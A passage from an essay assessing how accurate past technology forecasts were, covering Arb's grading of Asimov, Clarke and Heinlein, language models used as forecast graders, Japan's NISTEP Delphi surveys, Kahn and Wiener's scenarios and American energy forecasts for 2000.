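| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record quite impressive, because many of the hits were detailed and not obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's hits seemed less bold to Karnofsky, because they often predicted only that progress would not be too exciting. Heinlein did badly, with one hit and 16 misses among the difficult predictions. Some of his easier successes, such as predicting that there would be no time travel, were ones nobody could get wrong.

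Karnofsky said the three together could be called mediocre but not hopeless. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, similarly judged them neither great nor terrible.

Arb's data also provide a check on Wise's finding about effects, because they separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for the rest. Ambiguous cases are again left out.

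| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were less accurate when their forecasts involved the economy or culture. If ambiguous cases count as wrong, 31 percent of those forecasts were correct, compared with 42 percent of the others. Wise studied different forecasters from an earlier period, so the agreement between the two results is some evidence that the pattern is real. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how difficult the forecasts were, and graders may find it easier to confirm that a predicted machine exists than to confirm a claim about how people live.

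### What counts as a hit?

Critics of Karnofsky's conclusion hold that near misses should count as wrong. Counting them that way lowers the three writers' combined score from 44 to 37 percent. The effect is larger in small groups. For Asimov's difficult, purely technological predictions with definite dates, Karnofsky reports a score of 83 percent, based on five right and one wrong. Another four were ambiguous, and counting them as wrong lowers the score to 50 percent.

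The verdicts on single predictions are also debatable. In *Profiles of the Future*, which Arb dates to 1960, Clarke wrote that "we may one day have machines" that weave solid matter in three dimensions, from the atoms upwards. In its file on Clarke, Arb scored this as a correct prediction of 3D printing. A strict grader might refuse to score it, because a statement that something may happen one day can't turn out false. Another might mark it wrong, because 3D printers don't build things atom by atom.

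In the same book Clarke wrote that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients. He gave no date, but Arb assigned the prediction one, 1997, and marked it wrong with the note "Rare and dodgy". If another grader reversed both verdicts, Clarke's total would not change, so the total can vary less between graders than the individual judgements do.

Graders also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. In a 1986 book about life in 2019 (later than mid-century, but included in the sample), Clarke wrote a sentence about the jobs that robots would do. Arb split it into at least five predictions, marking undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and the inspection of nuclear plants as right, and companionship as wrong. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction might have called it a near miss, which Karnofsky's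 percentages exclude. That would lower Clarke's score by only 0.6 of a point, but making the same choice throughout the file could change it much more.

Difficulty ratings are no more settled. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty rating to 3 after Karnofsky had drafted the post. Karnofsky disagreed, because he found it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions still rated 4. People also disagree about forecasters' overall records. In 1997, a critic named Rye called Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, and Wright set out to dispute this in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*.

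Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. Hines reports that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, claimed to be exactly right 78 percent of the time and wrong only 3 percent. Karnofsky cites outside reviews of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Reviewers rated his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. They rated 52 percent of his predictions for 2019 outright false, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. When their predictions are read strictly as written, several well-known professional futurists score 10 percent or less. They made different predictions from Asimov and Clarke, often bolder ones, so strictness explains only some of the difference in scores.

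The larger disagreement is about what this record implies for AI forecasts. Karnofsky argues that the three writers were guessing casually, whereas recent AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in matching stated confidence to results. If casual guesses come true almost half the time, he reasons, careful ones deserve to be taken seriously. The critics reply that a success rate on vague, undated statements doesn't carry over to forecasts with a date and a probability, which are much easier to get wrong. They have a point, and Wise's finding that knowing more about the subject barely helped adds to it. But knowing a subject isn't the same as working hard on a forecast, and none of these studies measured the effect of effort.

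Karnofsky is more convincing when he separates overconfidence from ignorance. Kahn and Wiener could have been far too confident even though nearly half the predictions on their list came true. Whether that took any skill depends on how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky mentions two more papers on forecasting, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, but we can't tell which forecasters did better without knowing how hard their predictions were.

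### Language models as graders

Grading forecasts by hand is slow, so people have begun to use language models. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tried to reproduce part of Arb's work, using a newspaper article by Asimov and two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions across runs on the article. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. In a typical run the model found 15 predictions to Arb's 14. It matched ten of Arb's and gave seven of those the same score.

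Seven out of ten is respectable agreement for a task on which human judges differ so much, but ten predictions is a very small sample. Spicer also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, because the model had generally graded more harshly. The agreement therefore measures how well a model can imitate Arb's graders, and doesn't show whether they were too lenient. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* ran a similar test with a later model, o3-mini, and found it promising at extracting predictions. The model could grade only predictions about 2022 and 2023, because its knowledge ended in October 2023.

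Using a language model to grade old forecasts saves a lot of work. Arb's project took about eight weeks of work. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), Andrej Karpathy had GPT-5.1 judge what users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had written ten years earlier. The resulting *HN Time Capsule* (2025) covers 30 articles a day for December 2015 and grades each user's foresight. It took 930 calls to the model and cost about $60, or six or seven cents a discussion. At that price, researchers could grade large numbers of ordinary people's forecasts instead of returning to the same few famous names.

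Vague forecasts have an advantage even when grading takes little effort. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature on a topic up to a cutoff date and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Other models then looked for those ideas in later papers. Over 624 such trials on 52 topics, Qwen2.5, an open model, scored above OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while its successor Qwen3.5 scored below it. An assessment made without knowledge of the outcomes found that Qwen2.5's forecasts were broader. Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from breadth, and they warn against treating a match with a later paper as proof of precise foresight. Albright's judges faced the same difficulty with the forecast that computer use would become pervasive.

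### Scores and causes

A better grader would still judge only whether the forecast came true. In the 1986 book Clarke wrote that by 2019 "everyday passengers will sail along at Mach 2", twice the speed of sound. Arb rightly gave this a zero. Concorde was already carrying passengers at that speed when Clarke wrote, but the forecast would have received the same zero if engineers had never managed to build such an aircraft.

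Albright's scale uses "Not Yet" to separate late forecasts from wrong ones, but it doesn't distinguish technologies that are late because they don't work from those that are late because nobody will pay for them. A correct forecast can also be luck, because an error about the technology can cancel an error about the rest of the world. Human hibernation and nuclear excavation rank close together near the bottom of Kahn and Wiener's list, although in 1967 governments already had thousands of nuclear explosives and nobody knew how to make a person hibernate for months.

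## How many forecasts failed because something else changed?

To find out why forecasts failed, graders have to record a reason for each failure. Panels in Japan have done this for more than a thousand failed forecasts from a national Delphi survey, which the government has run about every five years since 1971. A Delphi survey puts the same questions to experts in two or more rounds and shows them the group's answers in between, so some of them move towards the majority. The Japanese experts estimate when each of several hundred developments, called topics, will happen over the next 30 years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, took over with the fifth survey. NISTEP researcher Yokoo (2011) writes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that no other country has kept up such surveys without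 interruption.

At the end of 2009, twelve panels of specialists preparing the ninth survey graded the topics from the first five surveys, which date from 1971 to 1992. They decided by discussion whether each topic had come true in full, in part or not at all. When a topic had not come true at all, they also gave a reason, using five categories.

| Reason for failure | Example | Survey | Forecast for |
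|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Treatments that stop cancer from spreading | 1992 | 2007 |
| Social problems | Organ transplants nearly as common as in Europe and the United States | 1992 | 2001 |
| Cost | Economic mining of deep-sea minerals | 1992 | 2006 |
| A rival technology | Widespread optical memory cards, for uses such as digital books | 1987 | 1997 |
| Low need | Widespread methods for growing 1.5 times as much rice per field | 1982 | 1998 |

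All the reasons except technical difficulty concern background conditions, but a background condition can block a forecast without changing. Concurrent change did not cause the failures of the Japanese forecasts about transplants and rice. Transplants needed bigger changes in the law and public attitudes than occurred. Japan allowed transplants from brain-dead donors only in 1997, under strict conditions. Japan had also been paying farmers to grow less rice since the early 1970s, so the need was already low when the experts answered.

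### What the panels found

The counts below come from NISTEP's *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査* (2010), the full report on the ninth survey. The last row adds them up.

| Survey | Topics graded | True in full | True in part | Not true | True at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 615 | 217 | 223 | 175 | 72% |
| 1977 | 645 | 185 | 259 | 201 | 69% |
| 1982 | 779 | 195 | 379 | 205 | 74% |
| 1987 | 1,018 | 172 | 527 | 319 | 69% |
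| 1992 | 995 | 95 | 596 | 304 | 69% |
| All five | 4,052 | 864 | 1,984 | 1,204 | 70% |

The Japanese panels used a more generous standard than Albright's judges, so their success rate of 70 percent is not directly comparable to the 45 percent the judges gave Kahn and Wiener. The 70 percent includes topics that were only partly true, and just 21 percent came true in full. A topic counted as partly true if it bundled two claims and one had come about, or if it was worded so loosely that the answer depended on how one read it. The panels also ignored timing, because it was often hard to say in which year something had happened. This means that a development experts expected in 1980 counts as a success even if cost delayed it until 2005.

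The choice of topics made the forecasts look slightly more accurate. The panels graded every topic due by 2009, plus any forecast for later that had already come true. Without those 101 early successes, the share that failed rises from 29.7 to 30.5 percent. Most of the failed topics also appeared in more than one survey. Stopping the spread of cancer was on the list in 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, each time forecast for about 15 to 20 years ahead, so the total counts that failure several times.

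Forecasts for the near future did best. In the first three surveys, more than 80 percent of the topics that experts expected within 15 years came true at least in part. The figure was about 70 percent for those expected in 16 to 20 years, about half for 21 to 25 years, and a little over 30 percent for those further away. Changes elsewhere in the world would produce this pattern, because more of them happen over a longer period. But experts also expected the hardest problems to take longest, and that alone could produce it.

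Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health, it explained more than three quarters of the failures in all five surveys. Cost mattered about as much as technical difficulty in energy, transport, construction, space and ocean engineering, and sometimes more. Social problems and low need accounted for a larger share of failures in the first two surveys, which included many topics about how people would live. In the 1977 survey, low need accounted for most of the failures in leisure and forestry. Technical difficulty accounted for a larger share in each later survey. The organisers had also changed what they asked about, so this trend doesn't mean the rest of the world had become more predictable.

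The best evidence of concurrent change comes from forecasts that failed because of rival technologies. The English version of Yokoo's article can be misread as attributing about 30 percent of all failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to rivals. The Japanese original, 横尾 (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, gives that figure only for the communications field. NISTEP also identifies communications as the field in the 1992 survey where rivals caused a relatively high share of the failures. The panels graded 61 communications topics from 1992 and found that about a third had not come true, so 30 percent of those failures is about six topics, while 30 percent of all the failures from that survey would be 91.

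Communications also had the highest rate of complete success in the 1992 survey, at 34 percent compared with 10 percent overall. Fast progress may explain both results, as it did with optical fibre and satellites.

### Thirteen failures from the 1992 survey

Yokoo lists 13 topics that experts in 1992 had expected by 2009 and that had not come about.

| Recorded reason | Topics |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty only (7) | Long-distance coherent optical communication; an HIV vaccine; storage that writes over a gigabyte per second; large amorphous solar cells with over 20% efficiency; treatments that stop cancer from spreading; industrial use of room-temperature superconductors; fast development of large, error-free software |
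| Technical, social and cost problems together (1) | Average five-year cancer survival above 70% |
| Social problems (2) | An international school for earth scientists; disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste |
| Cost (1) | Making patterns smaller than 10 nanometres with light from a particle accelerator |
| A rival technology (1) | An international ISDN network |
| Low need (1) | Instruments that detect a substance at one part per trillion |

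ISDN (Integrated Services Digital Network) carries calls and data over digital telephone lines. The experts expected it to cover almost every country by 2004. They were right that people would want to exchange data across borders, but other technologies, above all the internet, met that demand. The 1982 survey had included a forecast of an international data network, also covering almost every country, that users could reach directly from Japan's own network. Yokoo counts that forecast as a success. Both forecasts describe much the same service, but the later one also specified the technology.

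Only the ISDN case clearly involves a change after 1992. People already objected to having nuclear waste buried near them in 1992, so the experts may have expected opposition to fade. Demand for extremely sensitive instruments may never have been large. An expensive light source could have become less attractive because a competing one got cheaper, or been too expensive from the start.

These 13 are selected examples, so the share with a given reason doesn't show how often forecasts fail for that reason. Yokoo chose them from the 100 topics that respondents rated most important, so low need is probably a rarer reason among them than among failures generally.

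### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose we count a failure as due to concurrent change only if the topic would have come true had background conditions not changed after the survey. At most 29.7 percent of topics (1,204 of 4,052) can have failed this way, because that is the share that failed for any reason. The share would be that high only if changes in background conditions caused every failure, including the failure to develop an HIV vaccine.

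The recorded reasons lower the upper bound slightly. If each failure has one main reason and technical difficulty is the most common of the five reasons, it accounts for at least a fifth of the failures, or 241 topics. The other four reasons then account for at most 963 topics, or 23.8 percent of all topics.

We can get a lower bound by counting only topics that lost to a rival, since a rival that wins after the survey is a change by definition. About six of the 1992 communications topics qualify. Yokoo also names one from 1977 (a millimetre-wave radio system) and two from 1987 (the optical memory card and a type of high-speed switching equipment). The total is about nine topics, or 0.2 percent.

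| What is counted | Topics | Share of all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Rival technologies that can be identified | about 9 | 0.2% |
| Failures, minus the smallest possible number of technical ones | 963 | 23.8% |
| All failures | 1,204 | 29.7% |
| Everything that did not come true in full | 3,188 | 78.7% |

The bounds are this far apart mainly because NISTEP published the reasons as bar charts without the numbers. Of the 13 examples, one clearly failed because something else changed at the same time, and six had at least one recorded reason outside the technology. If the examples were typical, applying those proportions to the overall failure rate would give a narrower range of 2 to 14 percent of all topics, but they probably aren't typical.

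The last row of the table covers the 1,984 topics that came true only in part, for which the panels gave no reasons. Many of these could be technologies that work but have fewer users than the experts expected. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research organisation, studied the falling rate of complete success. According to its summary, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, forecasts about a technology's spread depend on social conditions and are hard to grade, so panels often marked them as partly true. Such forecasts rose from 19 percent of the topics in 1971 to 27 percent in 1992. Concurrent change may therefore have affected many forecasts that the panels counted as successes.

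### How reliable are the recorded reasons?

A panel of engineers may record a failure as technical when the deeper cause is that funding stopped. The panels blamed technical problems for most of the failures in space technology, a field that depends heavily on government budgets. NISTEP also found in every survey that topics the experts had rated as important came true more often, and took this as a sign that people had put more effort into them. If effort matters that much, few people had probably worked on some of the problems that looked technical in 2009. Lack of effort can't explain all of them, because governments and companies spent heavily on HIV and cancer research and still didn't produce an HIV vaccine or the treatments to stop cancer from spreading.

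Large solar cells made of amorphous silicon show how hard it can be to assign a failed forecast to one category. In 1987, experts forecast that such cells would exceed 20 percent efficiency and be in practical use by 1998, and in 1992 they moved the date to 2004. The expert panels recorded technical difficulty as the reason. But crystalline silicon was already more efficient and came to dominate the market, which made amorphous silicon less worth perfecting. In the ninth survey, the organisers asked about cheap thin-film cells of any material with the same efficiency.

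A forecast can also be recorded as failing for low need when a rival technology met the need instead. In 1987 experts forecast that by 2001 many people would subscribe to electronic newspapers sent by satellite or terrestrial broadcast and scrambled to keep out anyone who hadn't paid. This was close to the radio newspaper that Ogburn had considered 40 years earlier. The panels recorded low need, but people did want to read news on a screen, and they got it over the web. In other cases the need was probably low from the start. Yokoo found that experts had tended to rate topics in the low-need category as less important at the time of the survey.

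These two errors have opposite effects. Reclassifying failures from technical difficulty to lost funding or rivals would raise the share of failures due to concurrent change, while removing cases where the need was always low would lower it. Nobody has rechecked the topics to see which correction is larger.

The verdicts are also somewhat unstable. In 1994 assessors found that 16 percent of the 1977 topics had failed, but by 2009 the figure was 31 percent. Technologies seldom disappear once they arrive, so the later panels were either stricter or grading more of the difficult, long-range topics.

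Even when a forecast comes true, the expected benefits may not follow. In 1971 experts forecast that by 1986 a nationwide emergency medical network would get patients quickly to the right hospital. Yokoo says that Japan has basically built such a system. Yet experts in the ninth survey were again considering an emergency care system, one that could correct regional differences, and they expected it in 2021. Yokoo explains that an established system can become inadequate as society changes. Social change therefore undid some of the benefit expected from the 1971 forecast.

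The ninth survey asked both when a technology would work somewhere in the world and when people in Japan would be using it, which made it easier to separate the technology from its surroundings. For roads that absorb rainwater and are covered in plants, the answers were 2014 and 2021. Some respondents commented that absorbent paving already existed and that cost or traffic were obstacles to the rest. For regenerative medicine, hydrogen and nuclear energy, the dates were about ten years apart. If a forecast like this fails, a grader can at least check which date was wrong.

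The organisers also told respondents to assume that there would be no world war and no natural disaster large enough to overturn the economy and society, which made the answers conditional forecasts. In March 2011, about a year after the second round, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, and Japan later shut down all its reactors for a time. Japan's economy survived, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, and a grader would have to decide whether to count the nuclear forecasts as failures.

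A newer assessment, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again reports that about 70 percent had come true at least in part. The assessors used the same five reasons for failure, added a category for other reasons, and classified successes by whether new technical possibilities or people's needs had driven them. The published summary gives only the overall rate, so it does not narrow the bounds. NISTEP added a twelfth survey in 2025, according to 岸本 and 富澤's *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025), so more material is coming.

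### Forecasts that came true early

Other changes can also make a technology arrive early, and a count of failures misses these cases. In 1992 experts forecast that 227 topics would be realized in 2010 or later. The panels judged that 73 of them, or 32 percent, had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. These included 29 of the 46 topics in life science, but only 2 of 20 in energy and 1 of 19 in space.

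The experts had expected researchers to finish sequencing human DNA in 2010, but the international genome project announced in 2003 that it had finished. Better sequencing machines and cheaper computing helped, so a forecaster who assumed those technologies would stay at their 1992 level would have been too pessimistic. Better organisation and more money probably helped too.

Cloning was a larger surprise. In 1971 experts forecast that by 2000 it would be possible to clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned this way in 2015. In February 1997, just after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the middle of a range of opinions and so loses the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. If that is right, the forecast was wrong about the technology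 itself, and no other change is needed to explain the failure.

Only 5 of the 73 early arrivals had come true in full. Yokoo lists 13 that arrived more than five years early, including space tourism and a direct connection between a brain and a computer, but all 13 had come true only in part. The panels recorded no reasons for early success, so we can't calculate how often outside change was responsible. But outside change can also help forecasts come true, as well as cause them to fail.

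### Kahn and Wiener's worst misses

Albright's judges did not record why Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed, so the classification below is inferred from general history. It covers only the four forecasts the judges rated worst. The last column describes what might have happened if background conditions had stayed as they were in 1967.

| Forecast for 2000 | Likely cause of failure | With the background of 1967 |
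|---|---|---|
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Technical difficulty | Still wrong |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Technical difficulty | Still wrong |
| Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining | Social problems and law | Probably wrong |
| Cheap, reasonably effective missile defence from the ground | Technical difficulty and cost | Probably wrong |

Hibernation is the easiest to classify, because nobody has learned how to make people hibernate. The research may have lost some funding when interest in long crewed space flights fell, but hospitals would have wanted the technique anyway.

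Nuclear explosions can dig very large holes. An American test in 1962 left a crater about 1,280 feet across in the Nevada desert. But radioactive fallout made the public hostile and brought excavation projects into conflict with international law. The treaty that banned explosions whose fallout crossed a border dates from 1963, four years before the forecast. Opposition grew during the 1970s, so later changes may have ended an idea that was already in difficulty. It seems more likely that the forecast failed because Kahn and Wiener underestimated obstacles that already existed.

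Missile defence is the most mixed case. Hitting a missile is hard, and an attacker can respond to a defence by adding warheads or decoys, often for less than the defender pays to stop them. That response is part of the background, but it depends on the technology. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union then changed the background by restricting such defences. Without the treaty there would probably have been more missile defence by 2000, but there is little reason to think it would have been cheap.

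Two of the four failures therefore involved background conditions, but neither was clearly due to a change in those conditions after 1967. We can't generalize from these four to the other 50 or so forecasts that missed Albright's standard, because the lowest-rated forecasts are the most likely to contain ideas that were never feasible. Forecasts that just missed would have been more sensitive to changes in prices or laws.

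### Markets that never appeared

Steven Schnaars, a marketing specialist at the City University of New York, estimated in his book *Megamistakes* that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets materialised, according to Management Today's review, *Back to the future again* (1989). The figure can't be compared directly with the Japanese 70 percent, since a technology can come into practical use without creating a large market.

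Schnaars mainly blamed forecasters' optimism. They extended past trends too far, overrated the benefits of new products and expected mass production to lower prices too quickly. He observed that most new products never reach the stage of rapid growth, and that those that do, such as microwave ovens and fax machines, take decades to reach a mass market. He also blamed the mood of the 1960s, when the Apollo programme made almost anything seem possible and experts were nearly unanimous. Such agreement is a problem for Delphi surveys too, because showing experts the group's answers can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

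On this account, most of the markets failed for reasons that were present from the start. In the 1960s Goodyear tested car tyres with translucent pastel sidewalls, lit by bulbs inside, which it hoped would appeal to fashion-conscious women. The tyres could fail without any change in drivers' tastes. Schnaars advised forecasters to be conservative, which is probably good advice for market forecasts. The case for it is weaker for technology in general, because Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

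Some of the failures among Schnaars's examples had more than one cause. Gulf Oil, Standard Oil and Nestlé made biscuits, soups and cereals from oil. Perhaps nobody wanted to eat them, but the oil shock of 1973 would have hurt the business anyway. The big American car companies spent millions on jet-powered cars, which would also have suffered from expensive fuel. Either cause could have been enough to explain these failures, so a grader who must choose one will understate the other.

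The reviewer objected that Schnaars had dismissed some forecasts too early. By 1989 carbon fibre, computer-guided cars and teleshopping all looked possible again. The reviewer thought another item on Kahn and Wiener's list, the cheap automated production of one-of-a-kind goods, was still far off, because the world had only about 300 flexible manufacturing systems and most of them made engines. Teleshopping, at least, mainly lacked a complementary technology. Many people began to shop from home on a screen once they had the web.

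## Did forecasts of whole societies do better?

Most of the forecasts graded so far concerned a single technology or product. A scenario study describes one or more whole future societies, so writing one also requires thinking about incomes, politics and habits. If narrow forecasts failed mainly because they left these things out, scenario studies should have done better.

Kahn and Wiener forecast whole societies in 1967, in the same project as their list of 100 innovations, about 45 percent of which came true. They explained their method in an article for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which published the early work of a commission chaired by Daniel Bell.

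### How Kahn and Wiener built their futures

Kahn and Wiener started from a "multifold trend", a set of 13 connected tendencies in Western society, most of them centuries old. It included growing scientific knowledge, rising incomes, population growth, the move to cities, the declining importance of farming and mining, and a growing capacity for mass destruction. It also included an increasing pace of change and the spread of all these trends around the world. They thought the trends would very probably last at least another 33 years.

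Kahn and Wiener then projected figures such as population, literacy and gross national product (GNP, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year). They called the result a "surprise-free projection", meaning a future in which current trends and expectations continue without major shocks. They used judgement as well as extrapolation. Extending the growth of world population gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they settled on 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so their judgement removed most of the error.

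They used this projection to build a "standard world", in which they sorted countries by income, and eight "canonical variations" on it. In two of the variations countries cooperated more, in three they turned inward, and in three the world was more violent but had no large central war. The variations also differed in other ways, such as whether communism weakened or Europe and Japan became more dynamic.

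These eight worlds varied less than they seem to. In all of them, the ten major powers grew roughly as in the surprise-free projection. Kahn and Wiener thought it reasonable to assume that a cooperative world might grow faster than a violent one, but they left this effect out because it was not inevitable. Their scenarios therefore let politics vary without affecting growth, which is the subtler form of the fixed-background assumption.

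They acknowledged that they had excluded surprises such as war, revolution, depression and economic stagnation. They also considered how a surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have fared. It would have described a confident world under Western domination and missed two world wars, the fall of five dynasties, the Great Depression, communism and fascism. By their own account, the method would have failed badly over the previous two thirds of a century. They defended it by saying that 33 years without surprises would itself be very surprising, and that they meant the projection as a baseline for comparing other futures.

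Readers tend to forget such warnings. At a meeting of Bell's commission, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 forecast of 165 million Americans by 1990. The population was already 190 million in 1965. The man in charge of the forecast had said it would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle, "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider."

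### Growth and politics after 1967

The table compares some of Kahn and Wiener's projections with what happened.

| Subject | Projection for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| US population | 320 million | 281 million |
| US GNP in 1965 dollars | From under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, most likely near the top | About $2,200 billion |
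| Soviet Union | One of the leading powers, with 350 million people | Broke up in 1991 |
| Germany | Two states | One state from 1990 |
| China | Growth of 10 percent a year excluded as a surprise | Growth of nearly 10 percent a year from the late 1970s, on official figures |

American GNP was $692 billion in 1965, so the range implied annual growth of about 2.2 to 5.1 percent. Actual growth was about 3.3 percent, which was inside the range, but the range was very wide and the best estimate was well over 50 percent too high.

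One reason Kahn and Wiener gave for their optimism was that governments seemed to have learned how to keep their economies stable and growing. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would have been less hopeful if the violent booms and slumps of the interwar years had continued after 1945. Their optimism explicitly depended on this stability, which weakened within a few years of their forecast. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it supported Israel. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within months, and many rich countries then had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

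The economist John Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that productivity also rose less in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before, in the United States and most other developed countries. Small differences in growth rates have large effects over such periods. An economy growing by 5.1 percent a year becomes almost six times as large in 35 years, compared with about four times at 4.1 percent.

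It is unclear how much of the slowdown the oil shock caused. Productivity growth in the United States stayed low after oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, so oil can't be the whole explanation. Kay suspects that technology outside electronics had stopped advancing as fast as people in the 1960s expected. If so, Kahn and Wiener's growth forecast was wrong partly because they expected too much technological progress, the same mistake they made in their list of innovations.

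The fixed assumptions are clearest in the political projections. These assumed few, minor border changes for countries dating from before the First World War or soon after it. In them, the Soviet Union would be about as developed as Italy by 2000, and East Germany would become a middle-ranking power. Two of the eight variations included a weakening communist movement, but the Soviet state did not disappear in any of them. The projections were more accurate about Japan's rise and the relative decline of both superpowers.

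### Energy forecasts and the oil shock

Energy forecasts are the best way to measure the oil shock's effect on long-range forecasting, because many people forecast the same quantity for the same year. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts of American energy use for the year 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), at the bottom of the range in a government summary of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s.

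| Forecast | Published | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised after the embargo | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

For several decades before 1973, energy use grew in step with the economy. Dupree and West assumed this would continue and projected that energy use would grow 3.6 percent a year. After the embargo, people insulated buildings, bought more efficient cars and machines, and passed laws requiring efficiency, so the economy could grow with much less additional energy.

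By a rough calculation, the change in how much energy the economy needed for each dollar of output mattered more than slower economic growth. The American economy grew by about 3.2 percent a year from 1972 to 2000. If energy use had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 182 exajoules in 2000. Slower economic growth therefore explains about 19 of the 98 exajoules by which Dupree and West were wrong, and the change in energy use per dollar explains the other 79.

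Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is more surprising, because they had the prices right. They assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, which were about the average prices in 2000. Craig and colleagues cite a study by Sanstad and others, who found that models of this kind give the correct energy use only with prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's explanation is that the models didn't let new technology develop in response to prices. Hudson and Jorgenson let prices vary but held fixed how people respond to them.

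The 1963 forecast came closer to the outcome than the later ones, partly because it projected slower growth from the start. It was almost exactly right about 1980, but only because two errors happened to cancel. Energy use grew faster than projected in the 1960s and more slowly than projected after the embargo. Hans Landsberg, the lead author, later wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing", usually without realising it.

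One low forecast, a 1976 scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins, got total energy use in 2000 almost exactly right. In the scenario, efficiency and renewable energy replaced the growth of fossil fuels and nuclear power. But it had energy use falling by 2000, when actual use rose by 1.7 percent a year in the 1990s, and it overestimated the share of energy from renewables, which was 7 percent rather than 26 percent. Lovins wrote the scenario to show that such a future was possible if the country chose it, so it was closer to a conditional forecast than to a prediction.

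The engineer Chauncey Starr extended a trend to forecast that half of American energy would go into electricity by 2000, but the actual share was a third. High forecasts like this encouraged power companies to order nuclear plants. New orders stopped after demand slowed and the plants failed to get cheaper.

The oil company Shell handled the same uncertainty differently. In the 1960s a group under Pierre Wack wrote several scenarios for the company's managers, some with smooth growth and others with political limits on production. The most important danger they identified was the growing market power of a few producers, especially Saudi Arabia. Craig and colleagues report that this helped Shell react more readily to the 1973 embargo. Wack's group had made managers think about what they would do if an embargo happened, without predicting when one would happen or claiming that it was certain.

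### Do assumptions matter more than methods?

The political scientist William Ascher had studied this kind of failure before anyone could check the forecasts for 2000. His *Forecasting* (1978) examines about fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that accuracy depended more on a forecaster's core assumptions, meaning the basic picture of the setting in which a trend develops, than on the method. On this view, forecasters mostly use the method to work out what their assumptions already imply.

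A later episode in energy forecasting supports Ascher. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, spent several years and millions of dollars on an energy study that used large computer models. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions. A comparison of American power companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that elaborate statistical models did no better than extending trends and using judgement.

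Method also appears to matter. Mullins checked several hundred forecasts and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ascher, because choosing a method often means choosing an assumption. Someone who extends a trend assumes it will continue. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, argues that statistical forecasters tend to forget this assumption, or at least to leave it unstated.

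Some methods make the assumption easier to see. In the 1970s analysts at the California Energy Commission asked what people in the Sacramento area used electricity for. Nearly every home already had air conditioning, so demand for it could not keep growing as it had, and they correctly expected electricity growth to slow. A line through past totals would not have contained that information. (They could still have been wrong if people had started building much larger houses.)

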